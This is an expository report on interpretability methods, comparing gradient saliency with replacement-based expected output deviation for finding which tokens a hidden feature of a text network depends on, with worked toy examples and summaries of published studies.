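# Saliency and expected output deviation: two measures of which words matter to a hidden feature in a text network

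## Two ways to ask which words a hidden feature depends on

Saliency and expected output deviation measure how strongly a number inside a neural network depends on each word of the text the network reads. Saliency is the rate at which the number changes when the network's representation of a word shifts very slightly. Expected output deviation is the average amount the number moves when a researcher replaces the word with different substitutes and runs the network again for each one. Both measures score every word, but they can rank the words in opposite orders.

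### Tokens, embeddings and hidden features

A text network first splits its input into tokens, each of which may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers, often several hundred long) learned during training. Layers of arithmetic turn the embeddings into further vectors, and the last layer produces a prediction, such as the next word or whether a film review is favourable.

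A hidden feature here is any single number that the network computes between the embeddings and the prediction. The simplest kind is the activation of one neuron, which is one entry in an intermediate vector. Another is the value of a memory cell in an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and uses gates to control what its memory keeps. A hidden feature can also combine many neurons, for instance by measuring how far a vector of activations lies along a chosen direction.

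Researchers have found negation features both in single neurons and as directions. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained an LSTM to translate English into French on United Nations documents and listed the words that most activate individual neurons. The top ten for neuron 1960 were *no*, *No*, *not*, *nothing*, *nor*, *neither*, *or*, *none*, *whether* and *appeal*. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied the open-weight transformer language model Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a word such as "not", and searched the model's activations for a direction that separates the negated phrase from the plain one. By layer 4, they could tell almost perfectly from the activations at the phrase itself whether a "not" had come before it.

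A list of top words like the one for neuron 1960 summarizes the neuron's behavior across a whole corpus, but it doesn't show what the neuron depends on in a particular sentence. The translation network reads each sentence in both directions, so the activation at *appeal* may depend partly on any other word nearby. Finding out which words matter requires changing the sentence or calculating what a change would do.

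### The two definitions

Write h(x) for the value of the hidden feature on a text x, and xᵢ for the embedding of the text's i-th token. The saliency of a token is the size of the derivative of h with respect to that token's embedding, at the actual text:

saliency of token i = ‖∂h(x)/∂xᵢ‖

The derivative is a vector with as many entries as the embedding. The bars denote its norm, which is one of several ways to reduce the vector to a single score.

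The expected output deviation of a token is the average absolute change in h when draws from a stated replacement distribution q take the token's place:

expected output deviation of token i = E[ |h(x) − h(x with r in place of xᵢ)| ], with r drawn from q

In "expected output deviation", "output" means h, the feature's own value, not the network's prediction. The score depends on the choice of q, which can propose other plausible words or always supply a vector of zeros. With the zero vector, the average reduces to a single difference. Some authors use the signed change or its square.

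The two methods also require different amounts of computation. One backward pass, the calculation used in training to obtain derivatives, gives the saliency of every token for one feature. Replacement requires a separate run of the network for each draw at each token, although each run gives the new values of all the features.

Both formulas also work when h is not a hidden feature or x is not made of words. Replacing h with the network's final score for a label gives the usual tools for explaining a classifier's decision, and most of the literature on both measures comes from that setting. Replacing the embeddings with earlier activations gives measures of how one part of the network depends on another. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the techniques for words and for internal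 components are largely the same ones under different names. They group covering part of an image with overwriting internal activations, and plain gradients with attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of such overwriting.

The choice of target still affects the answer. Each prompt pair in the negation study is a small replacement experiment, comparing a sentence that has a "not" with one that lacks it. Zhou and colleagues ran the pairs through six open-weight models. The models preferred the correct answer on only 45 to 58 percent of the negated prompts, against more than 91 percent of the plain ones. Yet the negation shifted the balance between the two candidate answers in the right direction in at least 95 percent of pairs for every model. Someone who looked only at the final choice would often see no effect of "not", while the scores behind that choice, and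 the direction in the early layers of Llama, respond to it nearly every time.

### An example in which the measures disagree

A toy feature small enough to check by hand shows how the rankings can part. Let n be 1 if the sentence contains a negation word and 0 if it does not, let s be 1 if it contains an intensifier such as "really" and 0 otherwise, and let

h = σ(10n − 5) + 0.1s

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. No network learned this feature. It stands for a unit that responds to negation, with a faint side response to emphasis.

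In the sentence "the film is really not good", n = s = 1 and h is about 1.093. The slope of h in n is 10 × σ(5) × (1 − σ(5)), or about 0.066, and its slope in s is 0.1. If the replacement measure always uses 0 as the replacement, h falls to about 0.107 without the negation and to about 0.993 without the intensifier.

| Input | Slope at n = s = 1 | Change in h when the input becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|
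| Negation (n) | 0.066 | 0.987 |
| Intensifier (s) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Saliency ranks "really" first by a factor of one and a half, while replacement ranks "not" first by a factor of almost ten. The order reverses because the steep part of the S-curve lies between the only two values n can take.

Both columns are correct. If n and s each shrink by 0.01, h falls by about 0.0007 because of the negation and 0.001 because of the intensifier, as the slopes predict. But no sentence contains 99 percent of a negation word. A reader who wants to know what the feature responds to would surely want the second ranking, since removing "not" removes nine tenths of the feature's value. Real embeddings reduce this problem a little, because they are vectors of continuous numbers and the network can process a slightly shifted embedding, though it may not be the embedding of any token.

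### Other names for the same measures

The replacement measure goes by several names, with slightly different meanings. "Occlusion" comes from computer vision, where researchers covered patches of an image with grey squares to see how the prediction changed. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes the version for text, which sets the word's embedding to zero and subtracts the new output from the old. "Erasure" usually means the same operation. "Leave-one-out" comes from statistics, where it first meant refitting a model without one of its data points.

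The "omission score" of Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measures how much a hidden representation depends on a word. They delete the word, so that "the black dog is running" becomes "the dog is running", and compare the network's hidden vectors at the end of the two sentences. The score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between those vectors, so it describes a whole vector, not any single feature. One of their networks learned to predict what a captioned picture looks like. For the caption "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open", its scores peaked at "baby" and "bed". When they left out "baby", the picture that best matched the network's prediction was of a grown man lying on a bed.

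In research on the internals of language models, "ablation" means removing a component or overwriting its value. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) defines "resample ablation" as overwriting an activation with the value it takes on another input, drawn at random from the data, and averaging the resulting outputs over many draws. This is the replacement recipe applied to an activation instead of a word, except that it averages the outputs themselves rather than absolute differences. Usage varies even within this field. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies the term to a single replacement, using the activation from one altered version of the same prompt.

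In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) computed the "expected response" of a hidden unit to a word. They measured how much the unit changed at the step where the network read the word, and averaged this over all the word's occurrences in a corpus. Like expected output deviation, this measure targets a single hidden unit, but it doesn't replace the word, so it can't show what would have happened without it. Ming, Cao and colleagues avoided gradients partly because the derivatives of a recurrent network's hidden state are very sensitive to the state one step earlier.

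"Saliency" also has no settled meaning. Bastings and Filippova call the plain gradient "sensitivity" and keep "saliency" for scores that also account for the input's value, such as the gradient multiplied by the embedding. In this report, saliency always means the size of the gradient.

### Where the measures came from

Saliency came to language processing from computer vision, where it marked the pixels that most affect an image classifier. It had been applied to text by 2014, although Bastings and Filippova credit a 2016 paper with the move. In *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014) scored words by the absolute value of a derivative in a network that classified film reviews. They reasoned that when the derivative is large, a small change to the word affects the score a lot.

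Three of them, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, tested a variant of the idea later that year in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (2014). They used derivatives to rank the sentences of each review and gave only the top-ranked ones to a separate, simpler classifier. That classifier was right 82.8 percent of the time with the top fifth of the sentences, 83.0 percent with the full reviews, and 73.2 percent with a fifth chosen at random. So derivatives can pick out text that matters, at least for whole sentences and a final prediction.

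Later work on text usually cites *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2016). They approximated a sentiment classifier's score with a linear function around the actual input and took the absolute slope in each embedding dimension as that dimension's saliency. On "I hate the movie", "hate" had high saliency in all three of the networks they tried. The method did worse on "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the simplest network, a plain recurrent one, all the saliency fell on the second clause, yet the network correctly classed the sentence as very negative. It confidently classed "though the plot is interesting" alone as positive, so the first clause must have determined the classification of the full sentence, even though its slopes were close to zero. They concluded that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for strongly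 non-linear cases.

Later that year two of the same researchers proposed replacement as an alternative. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, set a word, an embedding dimension or a hidden unit to zero and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, averaged over examples. The sign of this score turned out to be informative. In the review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", for example, erasing "revelatory" helped the network reach the correct, negative label. They measured the effect only on the final label, not on hidden features, but expected output deviation generalises the same operation.

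They objected that saliency rests on an "overly strong assumption", that the score is a linear combination of the input features. Taken literally, this overstates the problem, because a slope can be computed for any smooth function, linear or not. Linearity is assumed only when someone reads the slope as the effect of removing the word. In the toy feature, the intensifier enters linearly, so its slope and its removal effect are both exactly 0.1. Reading the slope this way for the negation, which enters nonlinearly, gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of about fifteen. Erasure also makes an assumption, that zero is a fair stand-in for "no word here". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* makes the corresponding point that there is no particular reason to think zero is a neutral value for internal components.

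## How saliency is computed for a word

To compute saliency, a researcher runs the network once forwards and once backwards. On the forward run, the network processes the text and the software stores every intermediate value. The researcher then chooses which value to explain by picking both a feature and a position, because each neuron has a separate value at every token. In "the film is really not good", a negation neuron has one value at "not" and another at "good". Many language models process text from left to right, so the value at "not" cannot depend on "good", and its derivative with respect to "good" is exactly zero. To find out whether a word matters to a feature in such a model, the researcher has to pick the feature's value at that word or a later one.

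The backward run applies the chain rule. It starts with a derivative of 1 at the feature and works back to the embeddings, multiplying by the local slope of each operation. In the toy feature, only two operations lie between n and h. The S-curve has a slope of about 0.0066 at the actual input, and multiplying it by the weight of 10 gives the 0.066 computed earlier.

A real network has many routes from one embedding to the feature. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) writes the derivative as a sum over these routes, where each route adds the product of all the weights and slopes along it. A single unit on a flat part of its curve therefore reduces the contribution of every route through it to nearly zero, however large the other weights are. The formula does not cover networks that multiply activations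 together, as LSTM gates and attention do.

After the backward pass, each token has a vector with one slope per embedding dimension. With 768 dimensions, a common size, a six-word sentence yields 4,608 slopes, but most readers want one number per word.

### From a vector to one number

The vector can be reduced in several ways, which can give different results for the same gradients. The table shows four of them applied to three invented words with three-dimensional embeddings.

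| Word | Gradient | Embedding | Euclidean norm | Plain sum | Largest entry (absolute) | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −4, 1) | (0.2, 0.5, 0.4) | 5.10 | 0 | 4 | −1.0 |
| B | (2, 2, 2) | (0.3, 0.1, −0.4) | 3.46 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| C | (0, 0, 4.5) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) | 4.50 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The norm ranks A first, the sum ranks B first and the largest entry ranks C first.

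The Euclidean norm, the square root of the summed squares of the derivatives, is the rate at which h increases when the embedding moves in the steepest direction. For word A, a shift of 0.01 in that direction raises h by about 0.051. The plain sum of the derivatives is the rate at which h changes when every entry of the embedding increases by the same amount. For A this sum is zero, because the derivatives 3, 1 and −4 add up to zero, even though A has the largest norm of the three words. In at least one known LSTM, the summed saliency is always zero.

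The direction in which all entries of a word's embedding rise together is of little interest. If someone rotated the embedding space and adjusted the next layer's weights to match, the network would compute the same function of the text. The gradient's norm and gradient × input would stay the same, but the gradient's sum and largest entry would change because they depend partly on an arbitrary choice of axes.

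Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the matching entry of the embedding and adds the products. Unlike the norm, this score can be negative. A's score of −1.0 suggests that the word lowers the feature's activation.

### What a slope means when words are discrete

The embedding table holds a fixed list of vectors, so a small step away from the vector for "not" usually gives a vector that matches no word. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) faced this problem in *ADAPT* when they searched for prompts that strongly activate hidden features of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Researchers can find strongly activating images by repeatedly nudging the input along the gradient, but this does not work for text, so Cardoso and colleagues had to swap whole tokens.

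The gradient still gives an estimate for a swap. If token w replaces token v at position i, then

change in h ≈ (embedding of w − embedding of v) · ∂h/∂xᵢ

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The estimate extends the tangent at the actual text all the way to the new word. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses this formula and credits it to HotFlip, a method that Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018.

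If a replacement for word A has the embedding (0.3, 0.1, 0.4), the difference is (0.1, −0.4, 0) and the estimated change is 0.3 + 1.6 = 1.9. A second replacement at (0.6, 0.8, 0.4) is farther from A (0.5 compared with 0.41), but its estimated change is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The norm of A's gradient is 5.10 in both cases. This is the maximum estimated change per unit of distance, and a replacement reaches it only if it lies in the steepest direction. A large norm therefore doesn't guarantee that any real word would change the feature much, even where the tangent is accurate.

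One backward pass is enough to estimate the effect of every possible token swap. Cardoso and colleagues explain that looking up an embedding gives the same result as multiplying the embedding table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's index and 0 everywhere else. The backward pass can therefore continue to the one-hot vector and return a slope for every token in the vocabulary. The difference between two tokens' slopes estimates the effect of swapping one for the other. Computing the effects exactly takes a forward pass for each swap, according to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021). Six positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 would require about 300,000 forward passes.

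Researchers who search for prompts tend to use these estimates to filter candidates, then check the results. In its gradient-guided steps, ADAPT sampled new tokens from the 512 that the gradient ranked highest, ran the network on the resulting prompts and kept the ones that worked.

The tangent can also be taken at the other end of the swap. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) first replaces the word with a mask token, then uses the gradient at the mask to estimate how replacing the mask with each candidate word would change a classifier's log-probability. If the function is curved, the two tangents generally give different estimates of the same swap. Neither tangent helps with the toy feature, whose slope in n is as small at n = 0 as at n = 1.

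### Sensitivity and contribution

If the replacement is the zero vector, the swap formula estimates that h will fall by the gradient times the embedding, a quantity called gradient × input. It estimates how much the word contributes to h relative to a zero vector, whereas the gradient norm measures how sensitive h is to small changes in the word's embedding.

The norm measures sensitivity, while gradient × input estimates contribution. Bastings and Filippova, who take this distinction from Ancona and colleagues, note that a model can be sensitive to the input at a position even if the word there is not important. Word B, for example, has a norm of 3.46 but an estimated contribution of zero.

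An example from Ancona and colleagues makes the difference concrete. A model predicts total capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

The slopes are 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so a new dollar should go into the second. But if the investor has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes more of the final capital, $105,000 compared with $10,000.

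Ancona and colleagues say that the two kinds of score converge only when the model is linear, but linearity isn't sufficient, because their own linear example gives opposite rankings. Slopes and contributions can disagree simply because one input is much larger than another. Saturation can also make them disagree, and multiplying the slope by the input does not fix this. In the toy sentence, n and s are both 1, so gradient × input returns the two slopes, 0.066 and 0.1.

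The two scores also add up to only 0.166, while h is 1.093. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reserves the word "attribution" for methods that require completeness, meaning that the scores of all the inputs should add up to approximately the output. Plain gradients do not guarantee completeness.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed a gradient method that does satisfy completeness, up to a reference value. It requires a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of the text, and it averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

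IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂h/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual text. The formula gives one score per embedding dimension, and adding these gives the word's score. Positive and negative scores can safely cancel in this sum because each is a signed share of the change in h.

For the negation in the toy feature, with n = 0 as the baseline, the path crosses the steep part of the S-curve:

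| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of h in n | 0.066 | 0.701 | 2.5 | 0.701 | 0.066 |

Integrating the slope gives the total change, so the exact score is σ(5) − σ(−5) ≈ 0.987, the same as replacement gave. In practice, the software approximates the integral by adding up slopes at a finite number of points. Four evenly spaced points, ending at α = 1, give 0.992 here. A single point at α = 1 gives 0.066, the same as gradient × input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it was highly nonlinear.

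Integrated gradients give a word the same score as replacement does when the baseline x′ differs from the text x in only that word. The scores always add up to h(x) − h(x′), so that word's score must be the whole difference. Two forward passes would compute this difference exactly and more directly.

The usual baseline changes every word at once, and the scores can then differ from those found by replacing one word at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller value, so it gets the full score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. Setting either input alone to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so one-at-a-time replacement gives both inputs a score of 1. A third method averages over the orders in which the inputs could change and gives each a score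 of 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring the straight-line scores to this even split is "somewhat subjective".

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) extended the method to hidden units in *How Important Is a Neuron?*. Their "conductance" measures how much of an input's contribution to the final prediction flows through a given neuron. They used it to identify units that capture negation in a sentiment network. Conductance differs from a word's contribution to the neuron's own value, which the formula above gives when h is the neuron.

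Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared conductance with the effect of removing units one at a time from an image classifier, on 100 images. Conductance correlated at 0.79 with the resulting drop in the prediction score, while the unit's gradient times its activation, which requires only one slope, correlated at 0.92. They regard this as an artifact, since removing one unit is much like taking a single discrete slope. That is a fair defence of conductance as a measure of importance, but gradient times activation better predicted the effect of removing a single unit in that test.

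### The choice of baseline

An integrated gradient is relative to its baseline. If the baseline in the toy example is a sentence with a different negation word, such as "never", then n is 1 at both ends of the path and "not" scores 0. With a blurred baseline halfway between negation and no negation (n = 0.5), the score is 0.493. Each score is correct for its own baseline but means very little if the baseline isn't given.

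For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with all the embeddings set to zero. They acknowledge that this is not a valid text input, whereas a black image is a valid image. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so the zero vector represents a word with no importance. Bastings and Filippova mention a row of mask tokens as another option. The points between the baseline and the text are not sentences either, so the average includes slopes at inputs the network was not trained on.

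Sundararajan and colleagues also advise checking that the output is close to zero at the baseline, so that the scores divide up the output itself. This requirement is natural for a classifier's probability, but a hidden feature has no built-in neutral value, and a neuron may well be active on a row of zero vectors. The scores then account only for the difference between the neuron's activation on the input and its activation on the baseline.

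### Cost

Integrated gradients are much slower to compute than the plain gradient because they need a forward and a backward pass for every point on the path. Replacing each of n words with zero takes n + 1 forward passes. For a 30-word sentence and 100 points, integrated gradients need 100 forward and 100 backward passes, while exact replacement with zero needs only 31 forward passes. For a 2,000-token document and the same 100 points, replacement needs 2,001 forward passes, so integrated gradients take less computation. The plain gradient takes far less than either.

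### How much the reduction matters in real models

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, used verb agreement to test ways of reducing a word's gradient to a single score. They gave language models a new final layer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. A set of word scores passed if the highest-scoring noun had the same grammatical number as the predicted verb. On newspaper sentences, with a transformer and gradients averaged over 30 noisy copies of the input, gradient × input passed 84.2 percent of the time and the gradient norm 59.2 percent. With the plain, unaveraged gradient, gradient × input passed 55.1 percent of the time and the norm 60.4 percent.

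The test suits signed scores because, as Ding and Koehn point out, a noun of the wrong number should get a negative score, and a norm cannot be negative. A model may also rely on cues other than the grammatical ones, in which case a faithful score would fail the test.

In a much more recent comparison, by contrast, models agreed less on which tokens matter when influence was measured with gradient × input than with the length of the gradient. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) computed how strongly each token of 100 documents influences the log-probabilities of the tokens that follow in 16 language models, then correlated each model's ranking of the tokens with the consensus of the other 15. The average rank correlation was 0.772 for the length of the gradient, 0.776 for a gradient-based measure of sensitivity to substitution,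 and 0.657 for gradient × input. The gap remained when the consensus excluded the model's own family, with correlations of 0.677, 0.683 and 0.580.

The models and documents were the same in all three cases, so the drop comes from the reduction. A plausible reason is that gradient × input depends on each token's embedding as well as on the slope, and separately trained models need not agree on both. But Maiorca and colleagues studied next-token predictions, not hidden features, and they measured agreement between the sixteen models, which can be high even if the ranking fails to predict what happens when someone replaces a word.

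## How expected output deviation is computed

A slope only estimates what replacing a word would do to a hidden feature, whereas expected output deviation measures it. For one feature and one word, the researcher:

1. runs the network on the original text and records the feature's value;
2. removes the word and draws a substitute from the replacement distribution;
3. runs the network on the altered text and records the feature's new value at the same place in the sentence;
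4. subtracts the new value from the original value to get the change, D;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 with fresh substitutes and averages the size of D.

D is positive if the feature is higher with the original word than with the substitute.

### Signed, absolute and squared changes

A feature that responds to sentiment might have the value 0.5 on "the film is okay". If replacing "okay" with "great" raises it to 1 and replacing it with "awful" lowers it to 0, then D is −0.5 for "great" and +0.5 for "awful". When the two substitutes are equally likely, the signed mean of D is zero, even though each one changes the feature by 0.5.

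The mean absolute deviation drops the signs before averaging and gives 0.5. The root-mean-square deviation squares the changes, averages the squares and takes the square root, which also gives 0.5 here. The two differ when the changes vary in size, because squaring gives large changes more weight.

| Equally likely values of D | Signed mean | Mean absolute | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
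| +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 0, +1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The signed mean is still useful because it gives the direction of a word's effect. The sentiment feature has the same value with "okay" as it has on average across the substitutes, so a signed mean of zero correctly describes how far "okay" raises it. But that zero would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the feature depends on the word.

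### OLM and OLM-S

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, proposed a signed mean and a measure of spread to go with it. They used a language model to propose the substitutes and applied both measures to a classifier's probability for a label. With a hidden feature h in place of that probability, and μ for the average of h over the substitutes, the definitions are:

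OLM = h(x) − μ

OLM-S = √E[(h(x with r in place of xᵢ) − μ)²]

OLM is the signed mean of D. OLM-S is the standard deviation of the feature's value across the substitutes. Since h(x) is the same number in every draw, subtracting the new values from it does not alter their spread, so OLM-S is also the standard deviation of D. The mean square of any random quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance, which gives

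E[D²] = (E[D])² + Var(D) = OLM² + OLM-S²

The root-mean-square deviation therefore combines the two measures, and this holds for any replacement distribution.

Suppose that 30 percent of the substitutes for "not" in "the film is really not good" are also negations. Then, for the toy feature from earlier, σ(10n − 5) + 0.1s, D is 0 in 30 percent of draws and 0.9866 in the rest.

- OLM is 0.7 × 0.9866 = 0.691.
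- OLM-S is 0.9866 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.452.
- The root-mean-square deviation is 0.9866 × √0.7 = 0.825.

The squares of the first two numbers, 0.477 and 0.204, add up to 0.681, which is the square of 0.825. The mean absolute deviation is 0.691, the same as the OLM value, because no substitute raises the feature's value.

OLM-S does not depend on the actual word in the text. If the sentence had "quite" instead of "not" and the substitutes stayed the same, OLM would be −0.296 but OLM-S would still be 0.452. Harbecke and Alt present OLM-S as a measure of how sensitive the model is at a position, which makes it the natural counterpart of saliency. In their tests on the classifier RoBERTa, OLM-S correlated only loosely with the size of the gradient. The average correlation within a sentence was 0.37 for film reviews, 0.35 for pairs of sentences that may contradict each other, and 0.29 for judgements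 of grammar.

An example in Harbecke (2021), *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, shows how much OLM depends on the substitutes. A classifier rated the review "good film, but very glum." positive with a probability of 98 percent, and OLM counted "glum" as support for that rating. Of the language model's 100 proposed replacements for "glum", 26 were "bad", five were "dull" and three were "boring". Each of these words brought the probability of a positive rating below 6 percent. "Glum" got a positive score because the classifier rated the review more positively with "glum" than with such substitutes. Deleting words one at a time attributed the rating almost entirely to "good".

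### What takes the word's place

The simplest way to remove a word is to delete it. But deletion shortens the text and moves every later word up one place, and part of the measured change may come from that shift. Replacing the word with a constant keeps the length fixed. The constant can be a vector of zeros or the embedding of a special token, such as the padding token, which fills out short texts to a common length.

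The mean embedding of a corpus is also a constant. It is less extreme than zero in some networks, but it probably matches no actual word. A researcher can instead draw real words from a corpus according to their frequency, which puts words in odd places, as in "the film is really Tuesday good".

A language model can supply words that suit the sentence. The usual choice is BERT, which was trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, so it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) instead takes substitutes from the original token's nearest neighbours in embedding space, because these are the closest that discrete text allows to a small step. This may bring back the weakness of saliency, since the nearest neighbours of "not" may well be other negations,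 and the toy feature would not react to such a swap.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a substitute can degrade a network's output. It removes information about the input, which they call deletion, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, replacing "not" with a zero vector removes the negation, but it may also make the network treat the sentence as a different one, or as something unlike any training text. To keep spoofing small, they use optimisation to find the constant that disturbs the network's predictions least on average over a dataset.

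No random substitute drawn independently of the text can do better than the best constant. Its expected loss is an average of the losses from individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it. Li and Janson conclude that any loss beyond this minimum comes from spoofing.

They tested the method on GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They removed parts of the network one at a time, replacing each with a substitute value. In the median case, the optimised constant caused 11 percent of the loss caused by zero, 33 percent of the loss caused by the mean, and 18 percent of the loss caused by values taken from other prompts. They reasoned that most of a typical component's apparent importance under the older methods came from the substitute. The experiment removed internal components rather than words, and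 it measured loss on the final prediction rather than changes in a hidden feature.

For a hidden feature, the corresponding constant would minimise the average of D² over a corpus. The toy feature shows how the choice of replacement affects the score of "not", again assuming that 30 percent of the words that could appear in that position are negations.

| Replacement for "not" | Value of n | Signed mean of D |
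|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.987 |
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.874 |
| Random draws | 1 in 30% of draws, otherwise 0 | 0.691 |
| Optimised constant | 0.417 | 0.691 |

The mean and the random draws give different results because the S-curve is far from straight. At n = 0.3 the curve's height is 0.119, while its average height over the draws is 0.303. The best constant is the value of n at which the curve reaches that average height.

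In real classifiers, a word's score also depends on how the word is replaced. Harbecke and Alt found that OLM scores and deletion scores had average correlations of 0.60 for sentence pairs, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for grammar. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless you know the replacement distribution.

Researchers face the same choices when they replace something other than a word. For example, activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input, and a researcher can reset an LSTM's memory at a chosen step.

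### Measurements on hidden features

Most of this work explains a classifier's output, but several groups have applied related measures to values inside a network. Kádár and colleagues compute an omission score by deleting a word and comparing the hidden vectors at the end of the sentence with and without it. They computed this score for two networks that shared word embeddings but had different tasks. In the network that predicted what a captioned picture looks like, nouns had the highest scores, followed by adjectives and then verbs. In the network that predicted the next word, the scores were more even, and prepositions and determiners mattered relatively more.

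The omission score does not work for a single feature because it uses the angle between two vectors. With only one number in each vector, the score would be 0 if the numbers have the same sign and 2 if they have opposite signs, regardless of the size of the change. A single feature therefore needs the plain difference D.

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, did measure single neurons, and did so for all 18,432 in the feed-forward layers of a six-layer language model. They took texts that strongly activate a neuron and cut each one down to the shortest passage that kept at least half of the activation. They then replaced each remaining token with a padding token. Their score is the share of the activation that disappears:

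importance = 1 − (activation with padding / original activation)

So a token whose replacement reduces the activation from 4 to 1 scores 0.75. Foote and colleagues print the fraction inverted, which would give important tokens negative scores, but their explanation fits only the version used here. The score can be positive or negative, and it is computed from one fixed replacement.

In a later step, they asked a small language model for substitutes for the important tokens and kept those that preserved at least half of the activation. So they used padding to find which words a neuron's activation depends on, and plausible substitutes to find which other words would also activate it. This seems sensible, because a researcher can learn something about the neuron's meaning from a substitute that leaves the activation high, even though that substitute lowers the original word's average deviation.

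Ming and colleagues define a unit's "expected response" to a word as the unit's average change at the step where the network reads that word. This measures association, because it is computed without replacing anything in the text. For an LSTM, they measure the change in the memory cell's value. In an LSTM with 600 cells per layer, "he" produced a pattern of responses similar to that for "she" and very different from that for "for".

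Suppose a memory cell jumps when the network reads "not" and falls back at the next step, whatever the next word is. "Necessarily" often follows "not", so its expected response would be strongly negative, even though the cell would fall just as much if another word replaced it. The expected response is still useful for finding words that tend to accompany a change in a unit.

The same limit applies to more recent statistics of this type. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports how much of a sparse autoencoder feature's total activation falls on the 30 tokens with the highest average activation. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few learned directions. In 30 to 78 percent of features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, those 30 tokens accounted for more than half of the activation. This suggests that many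 features track particular words, but the surrounding words could still be the cause, so the paper also injects tokens into texts.

### Text unlike anything in training

The main objection to deleting words or replacing them with a constant is that this produces text unlike the network's training data, so the output may change because the text is strange and not because the word is gone. Harbecke and Alt imagine a sentiment classifier that treats broken grammar as a sign of a negative review. It rates "It's a masterpiece." positive but "It's a ." negative. Deletion would make many words in a positive review look important because removing them breaks the grammar, while the words in a negative review would look unimportant because the rating is already negative. Deletion could be misleading in the same way for a hidden feature, such as a neuron that responds to ungrammatical text and so activates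 more strongly whichever word is deleted.

In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) tested a real classifier that gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. When they replaced the second comma with a padding token, the probability fell to 0.890, although a comma is little evidence of a film's quality. They proposed instead averaging the classifier's predictions over the words BERT considers possible in that position, weighted by their probabilities. Replacing the comma with "not" would lower the prediction to 0.457, but BERT gave "not" a probability of only 0.002 there, so this replacement lowers the average by only 0.001.

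Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) note in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when someone replaces a word and a single trained network's output changes, the replacement is clearly the cause. They worry about where the network's reaction to unfamiliar text comes from. Suppose a classifier learns from single words, and a researcher then replaces each word with a mask token. The classifier never saw the mask during training, so its output for the mask depends largely on its starting weights and on arbitrary settings. Each word's score compares the output for that word with the output for the mask, so the scores partly reflect those weights and settings, although people expect them to reflect what the network learned from its data.

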